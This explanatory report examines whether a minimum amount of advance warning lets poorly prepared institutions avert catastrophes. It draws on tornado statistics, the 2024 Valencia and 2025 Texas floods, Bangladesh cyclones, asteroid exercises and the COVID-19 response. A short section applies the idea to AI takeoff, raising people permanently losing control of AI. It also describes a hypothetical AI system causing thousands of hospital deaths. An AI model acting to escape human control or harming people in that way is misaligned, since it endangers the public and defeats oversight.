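# How Advance Warning Affects Institutional Response to Catastrophic Risks

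## What warning time is and what has to happen within it

Most catastrophes come with some notice. Forecasters track a cyclone for days before it reaches land, doctors report unusual cases of pneumonia before an epidemic, and rains fail months before a famine. Governments, aid agencies and companies differ widely in how they use this notice. Would more of it let them prevent more disasters? And is there a minimum amount above which they succeed even if they have prepared badly?

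Sammy Martin's 2020 essay *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* proposes that there is such a minimum. (X-risks, or existential risks, are dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) The essay drew on the first months of COVID-19, when many governments that had planned poorly reacted more forcefully than forecasters had expected. It concluded that above some minimum of warning time, institutions that plan badly will still react strongly enough to avert the worst outcome. This report calls that conclusion the threshold claim. Martin words it more cautiously, writing that past the threshold there is "still a chance" of averting the worst, and that the threshold may look like "far too little time to do anything" to someone who judges by how the same institutions have behaved before. The claim depends on a late strong reaction, meaning forceful action that people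 take only once a danger looks imminent. Martin expects this reaction not to help where safety depends on planning ahead, or on doing more than immediate incentives reward. Because the claim is hedged, a single government's failure despite plenty of warning would not refute it, although a long run of such failures would count heavily against it.

### Warning time and response time

Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. The action has to be working by that moment, so it isn't enough to have issued the order. One danger can have several warning times because it can cause several harms. In an epidemic, the last chance to stop the disease from spreading at all may pass weeks before the last chance to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed.

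The length of warning time also depends on when counting starts. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group's *Planetary Defense Action Plan* (2018), a draft by a forum of space agencies, counts warning time only from when astronomers confirm that an asteroid or comet is on course to hit the Earth. Counting from the first usable sign holds institutions to a stricter standard, because it includes the time they spend doubting that sign.

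Response time is the time an institution needs to notice a danger, believe it is real, decide what to do, mobilise, and see its action take effect. If response time is longer than warning time, the response will fail to avert the harm it was meant to prevent, however vigorous it is.

Flood engineers work with an explicit sum of this sort. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-540* (1996), a technical letter on flood warning, starts from the time between the beginning of a storm and the moment the river reaches flood stage. From that it subtracts the time officials need to observe conditions, gather data, prepare a forecast and spread the warning:

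actual warning time = maximum potential warning time − recognition and reaction time

If a river takes ten hours to rise and officials use four of them, residents have six hours for everything else. Carsell, Pingel and Ford (2004) trace the benefit of a flood warning system to the time it saves at each step, including the choice of a response. West, in *Best In Brief*, summarises a shorter list from management theory, Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman's scheme for foreseeable surprises in business, which runs from recognition through prioritisation to mobilisation. Neither list includes the wait for an action to work, which can be long in an epidemic.

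How soon an institution notices a threat depends partly on its instruments. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* models a government that tightens and loosens restrictions according to case counts. When the counts came from rapid public tests with a 2-day delay instead of hospital tests with a 14-day delay, the simulated outbreak produced 80% fewer total cases, and restrictions were 6.7% lighter on average.

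Belief is harder to speed up, because earlier alarms are usually less reliable. *Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning* (Dotson and Peters, 1990) illustrates this trade-off with 29 years of records from a small creek in Nebraska, where 16 floods occurred at a downstream gauge. If officials had sounded an alarm whenever the flow at an upstream gauge passed 200 cubic feet per second, they would have sounded it 45 times, and residents would have had at least half an hour's notice of 69% of the floods. With the trigger at about 350 cubic feet per second, seven alarms in ten would have been genuine, but residents would have had that much notice of only 53% of the floods. A false alarm is a warning, or action taken on a warning, when the danger does not arrive, and each one makes people more likely to ignore the next warning. A more sensitive trigger can therefore help officials notice a flood sooner,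 only for that time to be lost because people are slower to believe the warning.

Decisions can stall even when the facts are available. Martin describes experts in early 2020 who played down their alarm for fear of causing panic, and suggests that a future disaster might bring a sudden shift from indifference to panic without any new information. If so, institutions lose much of their time believing a warning and deciding how to respond, and fear can shorten both stages.

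Fear helps much less with the last stage. On 13 March 2020, the British government told people with symptoms to isolate themselves. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that confirmed cases kept rising at the same pace for about nine days afterwards, increasing roughly eightfold. Part of the delay is in the data, because people fall ill some days after infection and reach a hospital and get tested some days after that. Transmission may slow at once while the counts still reflect earlier infections. But a government that tries a mild measure first and waits to see whether it is enough loses those nine days either way. Pellis and colleagues found that European countries did this repeatedly, introducing one stronger measure after another.

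### Kinds of warning and kinds of danger

A warning can be an expert forecast made before anything has happened. It can also be an early sign of the event itself, such as a first cluster of cases, or a warning shot, which is a smaller harmful event that shows a larger danger of the same kind is real.

Forecasts leave the most time to respond but are the easiest to doubt. The US Army Corps of Engineers noted that a forecast that a small stream will flood tomorrow is timely but probably not very accurate. One way to deal with this is to ask people to do less at first. The European Environment Agency's *Floods* distinguishes an early flood alert, which aims only to raise vigilance, from a flood warning, which gives a place and time and is meant to trigger evacuation or the strengthening of dikes. Early signs of the event itself are easier to believe than a forecast, but they leave less time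 to respond.

Warning shots don't indicate when a catastrophe will come, and people disagree about what they show. Martin cites SARS and MERS, two earlier and smaller coronavirus outbreaks, as lessons that people failed to learn. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system causes several thousand deaths in intensive care units. Hospitals report the deaths one at a time and blame a power cut or a bad firmware update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. The essay concludes that such an event warns only people who already know what it would mean. In a comment that a reader quotes beneath the essay, the writer Gwern goes further and calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". That seems too strong, because SARS was a smaller outbreak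 of the same kind whether or not anybody drew the lesson. But drawing the lesson takes time, which counts as part of the believing stage.

The effect of delay depends on the danger. An asteroid on a known orbit has a fixed arrival date, so a month's delay leaves a month less to respond but does not make the asteroid larger. An epidemic grows, so the same delay leaves a much larger problem. War and the building of a dangerous technology depend on decisions that people have not yet made, so nobody can say how much warning time is left. The warning may also change the danger by persuading the people involved to stop or to hurry. If they stop, the warning will later look like a false alarm.

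### Steps and slopes

The threshold claim implies that a graph of success against warning time should look like a step, with failure below some amount of warning and success above it. The alternative is a slope, on which each extra day of warning helps a little.

Longer warning appears to reduce flood damage to houses only up to a limit, because houses cannot be moved out of the way. A National Weather Service study of 116 stretches of river estimated that homes would suffer an expected $3 million in damage a year without any warning, and that warnings could prevent only about $1 million of it. Six to twelve hours to act would prevent at least two-thirds of that $1 million, on the generous assumption that local organisations were efficient and the public complied fully. More notice could prevent at most the remaining third.

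With a growing danger, the shape depends on which harm one has in mind, and invented numbers make this easiest to see. Suppose that 1,000 people have a disease and that the number doubles every 3 days, about the pace that Pellis and colleagues estimated for unchecked spread in Europe. Suppose also that the response, when it comes, stops the growth at once. A delay then multiplies the size of the danger by

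2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

where the doubling time is the time the growing quantity takes to double. A 7-day delay multiplies it by 2^(7/3), about 5, and leaves some 5,000 people ill in place of 1,000. A 14-day delay leaves about 25,000. Each day adds 26% to the day before and none of them stands out, so this is a slope, if a steepening one.

Now suppose that hospitals can cope until 10,000 people are ill. If the number starts at 1,000 and doubles every 3 days, it reaches 10,000 after 3 × log₂(10) days, or about 10. Hospitals keep working if the government acts on day 9 but not if it waits until day 11, so this harm comes as a sudden step even though the epidemic is the same. Doubling hospital capacity would delay the step by only 3 days, while slowing the spread so that cases double every 6 days would delay it by 10.

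Martin's illustration uses the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. Martin argues that the same late measures would have worked perfectly if the coronavirus had started with an R of 1.5 to 2, and would have been plainly inadequate if it had started with an R of 8. But R determines what share of transmission a government must prevent, which is half when R is 2 and seven-eighths when R is 8. Pellis and colleagues point out that R alone doesn't determine how fast an epidemic grows. An R of 2.2 fits an epidemic that doubles every 7.4 days as well as one that grows more than twice as fast. Martin's example therefore varies the strength of the reaction needed at least as much as the time available for it. More warning directly addresses only lateness, but a reaction can also fail because it is too weak.

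### When the action takes longer than the warning

A minimum warning time, where there is one, applies to a particular action. The US National Research Council's report *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) describes four ways of dealing with an asteroid. Evacuation and shelter are possible at very short notice. Striking the asteroid with a heavy spacecraft or setting off a nuclear explosion close to it requires years to decades of warning. Pulling it slowly off course with the gravity of a spacecraft flying alongside usually requires decades.

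Part of the reason is that a small push to an asteroid needs time to add up, as the European Space Agency's *Lessons learnt from simulated strike* explains. The National Research Council takes a shift of 15,000 kilometres as enough for a safe miss. Dividing that distance by the time available, and ignoring orbital mechanics, gives a drift of about 5 centimetres a second over ten years, or about a metre a second over six months.

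In April 2021, specialists at the Planetary Defense Conference rehearsed a response to an asteroid discovered about six months before it might hit Earth. *When It Strikes, Are We Ready?* (Ravan, De Groeve and colleagues, 2022) describes how later estimates in the scenario narrowed the impact to the region where Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic meet. Mission planners concluded that they could launch nothing in time to deflect the asteroid. A faster decision would not have helped, because there would have been no spacecraft to send even if every government had agreed on a deflection mission on the first afternoon.

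NASA (2021) judged that a more sensitive telescope survey, had one been running in 2014, would almost certainly have found the object, and that seven years of warning would have made a simple deflection feasible. A spacecraft ready for rapid launch might also have helped, but NASA noted that none existed. In this exercise, the threshold for deflection therefore lies somewhere between six months and seven years of warning. Six months might be enough for evacuation, although Ravan and colleagues warn that officials cannot empty an area of 100 by 1,000 kilometres when the impact will cover only 10 by 10, and would have to wait for a better estimate.

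A strong reaction that comes late can help institutions believe a warning and decide what to do faster, and with enough money it can speed up some of the mobilising, but it cannot shorten an incubation period or, beyond a point, the time needed to build a spacecraft. The threshold claim is most plausible where hesitation takes up most of the response time and the remedy is quick, such as staying at home.

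### Why the claim matters for AI

Martin studied the response to a virus partly to learn about AI. AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and it is called slow if it takes years and fast if it takes days to months. The fear is that people could permanently lose control of such systems. Martin describes a slow takeoff over a couple of years, in which the warning signs grow slightly every day, nobody learns from smaller disasters, and governments say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, and bans and restrictions on AI come just before the crisis, or "possibly, right when it is already too late". If the threshold claim holds for AI, a little warning is very valuable, even to governments that have wasted every earlier chance to prepare. People dispute whether lessons from a pandemic apply to AI, and Martin acknowledges that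 such an unfamiliar threat might not provoke the same reaction. One reader of the essay asked how slow a takeoff would have to be for the reaction to begin in time to help. The answer depends on the action, because a ban that a legislature could pass in a few weeks needs less warning than safety research that takes years.

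## Tornadoes, floods and cyclones: minutes, hours and days of warning

Tornado research comes closest to measuring a threshold. The United States has about a thousand tornadoes a year, and the National Weather Service records the lead time for each, which is how long before the tornado it issued a warning. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) used such records to compare casualties from more than 18,000 tornadoes that struck the contiguous United States between 1986 and 2002, adjusting for other features of the tornadoes that affect casualties.

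Warnings reduced injuries by over 40% at some lead times. Deaths also fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes. Oddly, longer lead times were associated with more deaths than no warning at all.

One explanation, which Simmons gave to Live Science in *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*, is that the size of the storm accounts for both the long warning and the deaths. The largest storms stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect, so they nearly always come with long lead times. The worst of them will probably kill or injure people in an ordinary house whether they had two minutes' notice or an hour's. Simmons also took seriously the possibility that people use the extra time badly, for instance by trying to outrun the tornado in a car, where they are much less safe than at home. Of 23 people who had just died in tornadoes in Oklahoma and Missouri, eight were in cars,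 though Simmons did not know whether they were fleeing or merely happened to be driving. Black and Ashley, in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings*, repeat a suggestion that people who see no tornado soon after a warning may decide it was a false alarm.

The first explanation seems much better. Only about 300 of the 18,000 tornadoes killed anybody, and the result for long warnings depends on five of those, which Simmons and Sutter considered too few to rely on. Later data also show that a simple comparison can mislead. In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*, Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain counted 22,587 tornadoes between October 2007 and December 2023. About 2% of those with a warning killed someone, compared with 0.8% of those without one. This is presumably because forecasters are better at catching strong tornadoes. Strong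 tornadoes made up 93% of the deadly tornadoes that had a warning, but only about a sixth of all tornadoes.

Chatwin and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between lead time and death in data going back to 1986. They did not separate strong tornadoes from weak ones when they compared the risk of death at different lead times, so extra minutes could still be useful. The finding also doesn't support the idea that long warnings are harmful.

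On the remaining evidence, the benefit of a warning grows with lead time and then levels off. In a 2011 book, which TraderPlanet quotes, Simmons and Sutter reported no additional reduction in casualties beyond 15 minutes. That is about what one would expect given the time it takes to hear a warning and reach a basement. Black and Ashley cite an estimate that automated phone calls or special radios can alert about 90% of people within roughly ten minutes, while sirens alert 40% in that time and the media only 10%. A household then needs a few minutes to get to its safest room, and once everybody is there, more notice helps little. If alerts reached people more slowly, the benefit would presumably level off later.

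### False alarms and the public

On average, 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Longer lead times would probably produce more false alarms, as earlier alarms did on the Nebraska creek, and people could die if they stop responding to warnings.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter examined whether tornadoes kill more people in places with a higher false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). They estimated that a tornado would kill between 12% and 29% more people where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal.

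Casualties are only indirect evidence of how people behave, however, and people's own accounts are less clear. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people, within a month of a warning, what they had done. The actual false alarm ratio in a person's county predicted whether they had taken protective action, but not how many false alarms they thought there had been, so it is hard to see how weariness with false alarms could be the reason. In four surveys covering 4,162 people in the southeastern states, Lim, Liu and Egnoto found no link between the actual ratio and protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

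False alarms may well increase deaths, but the size of the effect and its mechanism are uncertain. After a tornado outbreak in 2011, forecasters came under pressure to issue fewer false alarms, and they seem to have responded by waiting for firmer evidence. Chatwin and colleagues found that the share of tornadoes arriving without warning rose from 34% in late 2007–2011 to 47% in 2012–2023. If Simmons and Sutter are right, trading lead time for fewer false alarms probably had little effect on the number of deaths, because they estimated that the two have effects of about the same size.

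### Valencia, October 2024

Households can act on a tornado warning by themselves, but when a flood threatens whole towns, residents depend much more on officials to tell them where the water is going and what to do. On 29 October 2024, floods killed 229 people in the Spanish region of Valencia. *DANA del 29 de octubre de 2024* (DANA is the Spanish abbreviation for this type of storm), a report by the state weather agency AEMET, describes rain systems that stayed over the same areas for much of the day.

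AEMET had forecast heavy rain. It updated an orange alert at about 6:40 a.m. and issued a red one at about 7:30, according to a chronology by Orain (2025), and it extended the red alert to more of Valencia during the day. Calls to the emergency number rose significantly from 3 p.m., according to official figures reported by The Olive Press (2025). Around then, the regional government called a meeting of its emergency committee but scheduled it for 5 p.m., according to Particle.news' *Judge Says Late Cecopi Cost Lives, Orders Broadcaster Footage*, a summary of the investigating judge's rulings.

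The technician who later validated the alert to residents' phones told the judge that he first heard about sending one at 6:36 p.m. By then the Poyo ravine was beginning to overflow in the suburbs south of the city, as Ara's *The technician who validated the DANA alert* recounts. A draft text existed at 6:37 p.m., according to Particle.news' *Court Files Show Valencia Drafted Es-Alert at 18:37*. The government sent the alert at 8:11 p.m. Most of the victims had disappeared between 7 and 8 p.m., many of them in garages and on ground floors, according to the judge's first report, summarised in Safe Communities Portugal's *Spain/Floods*. Ara's *112 received more than 15,000 calls for the DANA* reports that more than 15,000 of the day's 19,821 emergency calls came in before the alert.

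The alert therefore went out more than twelve hours after the first red warning, and about an hour and a half after officials had a text to send. Officials spent most of the twelve hours coming to believe the threat and deciding what to do. The earlier part of the delay is partly excusable, since a red warning for rain doesn't identify the ravine that will overflow or the streets it will flood. But by 3 p.m. officials also had a growing number of emergency calls as evidence, and they still waited two hours to meet.

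The last hour and a half is harder to excuse. Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert* reports a technician's testimony that Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister responsible for emergencies, had ordered that nothing go out until she authorised it. Workers who learned that the Poyo was overflowing also did not tell the emergency committee. People dispute whether the absence of the regional president, Carlos Mazón, contributed to the delay. His party says his participation was not crucial because he was in touch with Pradas by phone. A year after the flood, Ara reported that the judge's investigation had not resolved the matter.

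If the government had sent its draft at 6:37 p.m., people would have had over 20 minutes before the worst hour began. That is more than the 15 minutes beyond which extra warning time stops helping in tornadoes, and many people could have reached safety by climbing a flight of stairs. But most of the victims were elderly people with little mobility, and some would have needed help with the stairs. The judge also noted that the message told people to stay at home but did not tell them to seek higher ground. Sending the same message earlier might have kept some people out of their garages but left others on the ground floor.

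### The Texas Hill Country, July 2025

Eight months later, on the Guadalupe River in Texas, a warning reached phones well before the water arrived, but most of the people who should have acted on it were asleep. The flood in the early hours of 4 July 2025 was part of a wider disaster that killed at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County. Two official investigations give the flood's timing almost to the minute: the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) and the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026).

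State emergency managers held a briefing for local officials at 10 a.m. on 3 July, and the committees found no sign that anyone from Kerr County joined it. At 1:18 p.m. the National Weather Service issued a flood watch, which means that flooding is possible. The county's emergency plan called for increased readiness during a watch, but the emergency coordinator was at home, ill and off duty, and nobody was standing in for him. The county judge, who heads emergency management, was out of the county, and the sheriff saw no reason to prepare and went to bed.

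At 1:14 a.m. the Weather Service sent a flash flood warning to phones in the area. The river at Hunt reached flood stage 106 minutes later and crested at 37.5 feet at 5:10 a.m. Residents of Kerrville, less than ten miles downstream, got a phone alert only 26 minutes before the river there reached flood stage. Forecasters had predicted moderate flooding at Kerrville two hours earlier, at 3:33 a.m., but they issued that forecast as a river flood warning, which the system does not send to phones.

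From about 3:38 a.m., forecasters tried to phone the county for local reports, because the fork of the river above Hunt had no gauges. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the emergency coordinator at 6:19. At 4:22, a volunteer fire chief had asked the county to send its own mass alert. A sergeant approved the request a minute later, but overwhelmed dispatchers did not send the alert for another 40 minutes, according to the Texas Tribune's *Top two Kerr County emergency officials say they were asleep* (2025). CBS News describes recordings in which the alert had still not gone out by 5:11. The county's main failure was that officials did not notice the danger in time, but even an official who was awake and had approval could not get an alert out quickly.

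Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp about five miles upstream of Hunt, lost 25 campers, two counsellors and its co-director, Dick Eastland. Eastland was awake and watching the weather. At 1:45 a.m. he woke his son Edward, and the grounds crew spent the next half-hour moving boats and other equipment away from the river. At about 2:30, counsellors from the two cabins nearest the river ran to the office to say that water was coming in. The Eastlands went to look, decided it was running off the hill, and approved soaking it up with towels. Dick Eastland began evacuating the cabins at about 3 a.m., after a guard radioed that her gatehouse was flooding.

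Eastland, Edward and the night watchman moved the girls by car, a few cabins at a time. Nobody used the camp's loudspeakers. At least 39 other adults were available to help but had no assigned part in an evacuation. By the third trip the water was too high for the remaining girls to walk out. The committees concluded that everyone could have reached higher ground on foot at any time between the 1:14 warning and the start of the evacuation. Some girls walked to a hall on slightly higher ground as late as the second trip, so an order over the loudspeakers at 3 a.m. might still have been enough.

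Camp Mystic's written instructions were to stay in the cabins during a flood and wait to be told what to do. There was some reason to stay put. In 1987 another camp, about 40 miles to the east, put its campers on a bus to escape a flood, but the water overtook them and ten drowned. In one of Camp Mystic's cabins in 2025, the girls survived by floating on mattresses up into the rafters. But the staff had no plan for a flood that filled the cabins. The camp had handled an earlier flood better. In July 1932 the river at Hunt rose to 36.6 feet, about a foot short of the 2025 level, and washed away at least three of the camp's cabins. The campers were at lunch, and the director sent them out the back door and up a hill.

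False alarms could have slowed the reaction along the river, but they probably don't explain it at Camp Mystic. Kerr County Lead (2026) reports that this was the ninth such warning for the river corridor since 2020 and that the first eight had expired without mass casualties. The local forecast office also labels all its flash flood warnings as serious enough to send to phones, so getting an alert did not distinguish this warning from earlier ones. At Camp Mystic, however, there had been only two flash flood warnings during the summer camp season since October 2007, too few to make anyone complacent, and most of the adults there were asleep and did not know about this one.

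The two floods are evidence against any threshold measured in hours. Valencia's government had half a day and let it run out, while Camp Mystic had an hour and three-quarters and needed only a few minutes' walk. In both places people acted forcefully once they could see the water in front of them, as the threshold claim predicts, but a flash flood becomes deadly very soon after it becomes obvious.

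### Bangladesh's cyclones

Cyclones allow days of preparation, and cyclone deaths in Bangladesh have fallen sharply since 1970. The Bhola cyclone that year killed an estimated 300,000 people according to the World Bank (2020), and other estimates reach 500,000. A cyclone in 1991 killed about 139,000. Sidr killed between 3,400 and 4,200 in 2007, and Amphan killed about 20 in 2020.

Weaker winds don't explain the fall in deaths between 1991 and 2007. ICCCAD's *50 years of cyclone preparedness success in saving lives but not livelihood* gives a wind speed of 260 kilometres an hour for the 1991 cyclone and a similar speed for Sidr in 2007, but Sidr killed about 97% fewer people.

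Forecasts and warnings have improved since 1970, when, according to the World Bank, Bangladesh had neither satellite tracking of storms nor community-based warning systems. But it also had almost nowhere to send people. RedR UK, a humanitarian charity, counts 42 cyclone shelters in 1970 and more than 12,000 today, which serve nearly 5 million people, or about 400 per shelter. If the 1970 shelters were of similar size, they could have held some 17,000 people, about one for every 18 who died even on the lower estimate. Even with a perfect forecast a week ahead, most of the victims would have had no cyclone shelter to go to. Some could have moved inland or found a solid building, so this calculation understates what a warning alone might have done, but the shortage of shelters was very large.

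*Factors of cyclone disaster deaths in coastal Bangladesh* draws on interviews with 362 people along the coast. It found that in the past, people died in fragile houses, or while holding on to trees or floating in the water, because the coast lacked strong homes and public shelters.

Shelters would have achieved much less without warnings, since people have to know when to leave home. The authorities evacuated coastal residents before Sidr and Amphan, and Dialogue Earth credits the warning system, the shelters and a large volunteer programme. All of these grew over the same decades, so the death tolls don't show how much each contributed. They do suggest that warnings and shelters make each other more effective. A shelter within walking distance shortens the response time, so a given forecast is more useful, and a better forecast gives more people time to reach the shelter.

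Days of warning save lives in Bangladesh largely because people built shelters and trained volunteers years before any given storm. Bangladesh is therefore weak evidence for the threshold claim, which is about institutions that have planned badly.

Where cyclones come ashore has also been important in reducing deaths. Living Deltas' *Managing Cyclones in Bangladesh* warns that several factors besides preparation contributed to the fall in deaths between 1970 and Sidr. Islam, a researcher quoted by BGU, argues that every severe cyclone since 1991 has come ashore either at the Sundarbans, a coastal forest that weakens storms, or about 90 to 100 kilometres west of the country's western border. The 1991 cyclone struck the eastern coast, around Chattogram and Cox's Bazar. Islam expects a severe cyclone there or on the central coast to kill more people than the recent ones have.

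## COVID-19 from January to March 2020: the same warning, different responses

Cyclones differ, so it is hard to tell how much of a low death toll is due to the warning and how much to the storm. COVID-19 allows a fairer comparison because almost every government had public warning of the same virus within the same few weeks in January 2020, and they responded very differently.

### What governments could know, and when

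The earliest sign was a private test result with the words "SARS coronavirus" at the top. The head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital received it on the afternoon of 30 December 2019, according to the BBC's *Five days that shaped the outbreak*.

On 31 December 2019, officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases. They suspected a virus and advised people to avoid public places, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Who knew what when*. Storyfa's *The email that alerted the UK's top scientists to Covid* describes how Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, forwarded an alert about the outbreak to the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, on 3 January. The UK government's *Understanding the pathogen* records that scientists generated the first genetic sequence of the virus the same day and that it became public on 10 January.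 Any well-equipped laboratory could then start designing a test.

Chinese state media reported the first known death on 11 January, and the authorities closed off Wuhan on 23 January, according to the timeline in Planet Radio's *Everything you need to know about the Covid-19 public inquiry starting today*. The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met on 22 January (*Precautionary SAGE 1 minutes*, 2020). The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January. Italy had a serious outbreak by late February and imposed Europe's first national lockdown on 9 March, two days before the WHO declared a pandemic.

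When Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December, an official could reasonably have expected nothing to come of it, since most such clusters don't turn into pandemics. That expectation was much harder to justify after 23 January, when China locked down the city of 11 million people. The United Kingdom locked down 60 days after that, and 83 days after the announcement.

One important uncertainty was whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. The SARS outbreak, an earlier warning, was a misleading guide. According to a first-person account that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published as evidence, people without symptoms rarely or never passed on SARS, so isolating the sick was enough to break a chain of infection. The Inquiry later criticised the failure to assume that the new virus was different, in a finding quoted in Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's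 Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* (2025).

### The United Kingdom's lost month

*Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025) gives the fullest account of the British response. It is the second report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, and covers the UK government and those of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Hallett concluded that the response of all four governments was "too little, too late".

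Hallett, in her *Chair's Statement*, called February 2020 "a lost month". Scientific advisers had learned that many more people in China were seriously ill than the official figures showed, and that the virus had spread beyond the country. All four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case it would infect up to 80% of the population. Yet the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's crisis committee, until 2 March. The BMA, the doctors' union, says that neither COBRA nor the cabinet met during the February school holiday.

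Some of the delay occurred because laboratories could test few people, so officials did not see how far the virus had already spread. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated.

Ministers were also slow to believe the threat, partly because they thought the country was ready for it. The Department of Health and Social Care gave them misleading assurances that it was, but Hallett's first report concluded that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. False assurances, like repeated false alarms, can give people a reason to discount the next warning.

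Scientific advice also contributed to the delay in deciding. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the government's scientific advisers underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and initially advised holding restrictions back until nearer the peak. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, accuses the Inquiry of rewriting history and says that experts "advised us to do almost nothing". He and Hallett seem closer on this point than his tone suggests. But she also found that the government never gave SAGE clear objectives, and that none of the four governments had planned for a lockdown.

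On 16 March the UK government advised people to avoid social contact and asked whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. A week later it ordered everyone to stay at home. Hallett argues that if the advisory measures had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or "conceivably" unnecessary, because there would have been time to see whether the advice was working.

The second possibility looks doubtful. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21% a day before any measures took effect and by about 6% a day under the advisory ones. That is a large improvement, but an epidemic growing by 6% a day still doubles in 12 days. If the government had advised the public earlier, it would have had more time but would probably still have needed stronger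 measures eventually.

### What SARS and MERS left behind in Taiwan and South Korea

South Korea and Taiwan had no more warning than the UK, and if anything had less, since they confirmed their first cases on 20 and 21 January, about ten days before the UK did.

SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003. Afterwards the government set up a permanent command centre for epidemics and strengthened its disease control law, so that one body could direct other ministries in a crisis. On 31 December 2019, the day of Wuhan's announcement, health officers began boarding flights from the city to check passengers for symptoms. The government activated its epidemic command on 20 January, before it had found a case. Staff then linked health insurance records with travel records, so that doctors could see whether a patient had recently been to an affected area. Taiwan recorded seven deaths from COVID-19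 in 2020 and never imposed a national lockdown.

South Korea's lesson was more recent, from a 2015 outbreak of MERS that infected 186 people there and killed 38. *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024) lists this outbreak, which occurred in healthcare facilities, among past epidemics. Afterwards, the government hired more epidemic investigators and gave them legal power to trace contacts through phone and card records. It also changed the law to let regulators authorise new tests quickly in an emergency, which they did in early February 2020. When a large cluster appeared in the city of Daegu later that month, laboratories could soon test more than 10,000 people a day, and new cases fell from about 900 a day to about 100 in roughly two weeks. By the end of June, South Korea had recorded fewer than 300 COVID-19 deaths, compared with tens of thousands in England,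 which has a similar population.

The earlier SARS and MERS outbreaks shortened these governments' response time in 2020, though they gave no extra days of warning. Officials had tests to detect cases, a recent reason to believe the danger, and legal powers already in place. Like the shelters in Bangladesh, this is stronger evidence for the value of preparation than for the threshold claim.

The earlier outbreaks don't explain all of the difference. Taiwan could also control its borders more easily than most places, although Britain is an island too. Canada lost 44 people to SARS but had a far deadlier first wave of COVID-19 than either Taiwan or South Korea, so experience of an earlier outbreak isn't enough to prevent a deadly first wave.

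### What a week of delay cost

Several groups have estimated how many deaths governments would have prevented by acting a week sooner. Their estimates range from about a sixth of deaths to about three-quarters, mostly because the researchers measured different things.

Arnold and colleagues used the simplest method, treating each day's confirmed cases as a multiple of the previous day's and looking for the dates when that multiple changed. Cases in England grew uncontrolled until 20 to 23 March, grew more slowly until early April, and then shrank by about 4% a day. When they moved both changes a week earlier in the model, confirmed cases up to 1 June fell by 74% and deaths fell by about 34,000.

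The 74% comes almost entirely from the early growth rate. A week of growth at 21% a day multiplies an epidemic by

1.21⁷ ≈ 3.8

so taking that week away leaves 1 ÷ 3.8, or about 26%, of the cases. Taking two weeks away leaves 7%, which again matches the 93% reduction that Arnold and colleagues found.

The Inquiry's figure of "approximately 23,000 fewer deaths" comes from a more elaborate model. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) simulated infection in England's seven health service regions, modelling care homes and hospitals separately. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys. In the model, acting a week earlier reduced deaths up to 1 July from an estimated 48,600 to 25,600. The 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 15,900 to 38,400, so the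 saving could have been as small as about 10,000 or as large as about 33,000. Acting a week later would have raised deaths to 132,800.

Care homes probably explain part of the gap between these two estimates for England. Arnold and colleagues assumed that deaths would fall in step with cases, though they warned that the measures would have worked less well in care homes. In the model by Knock and colleagues, more than a quarter of deaths were among care home residents. Infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown began because staff cannot keep their distance from the people they look after.

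In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled the spread of infection within and between counties, using reported cases, deaths and data on people's movements. They estimated how much transmission fell in each county between 15 March and 3 May, then reran the model with the same reductions one or two weeks earlier. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of their preprint, gives the results as 54% fewer deaths if the reductions had come one week earlier and 83% fewer if they had come two weeks earlier.

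In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, Amuedo-Dorantes, Kaushal and Muchow (2020) compared US counties that adopted restrictions at different speeds, rather than simulating an epidemic. They found that adopting restrictions a day earlier was associated with a 2.4% lower death rate. Compounded over a week, that is about 16%, much smaller than the 54% from Pei and colleagues.

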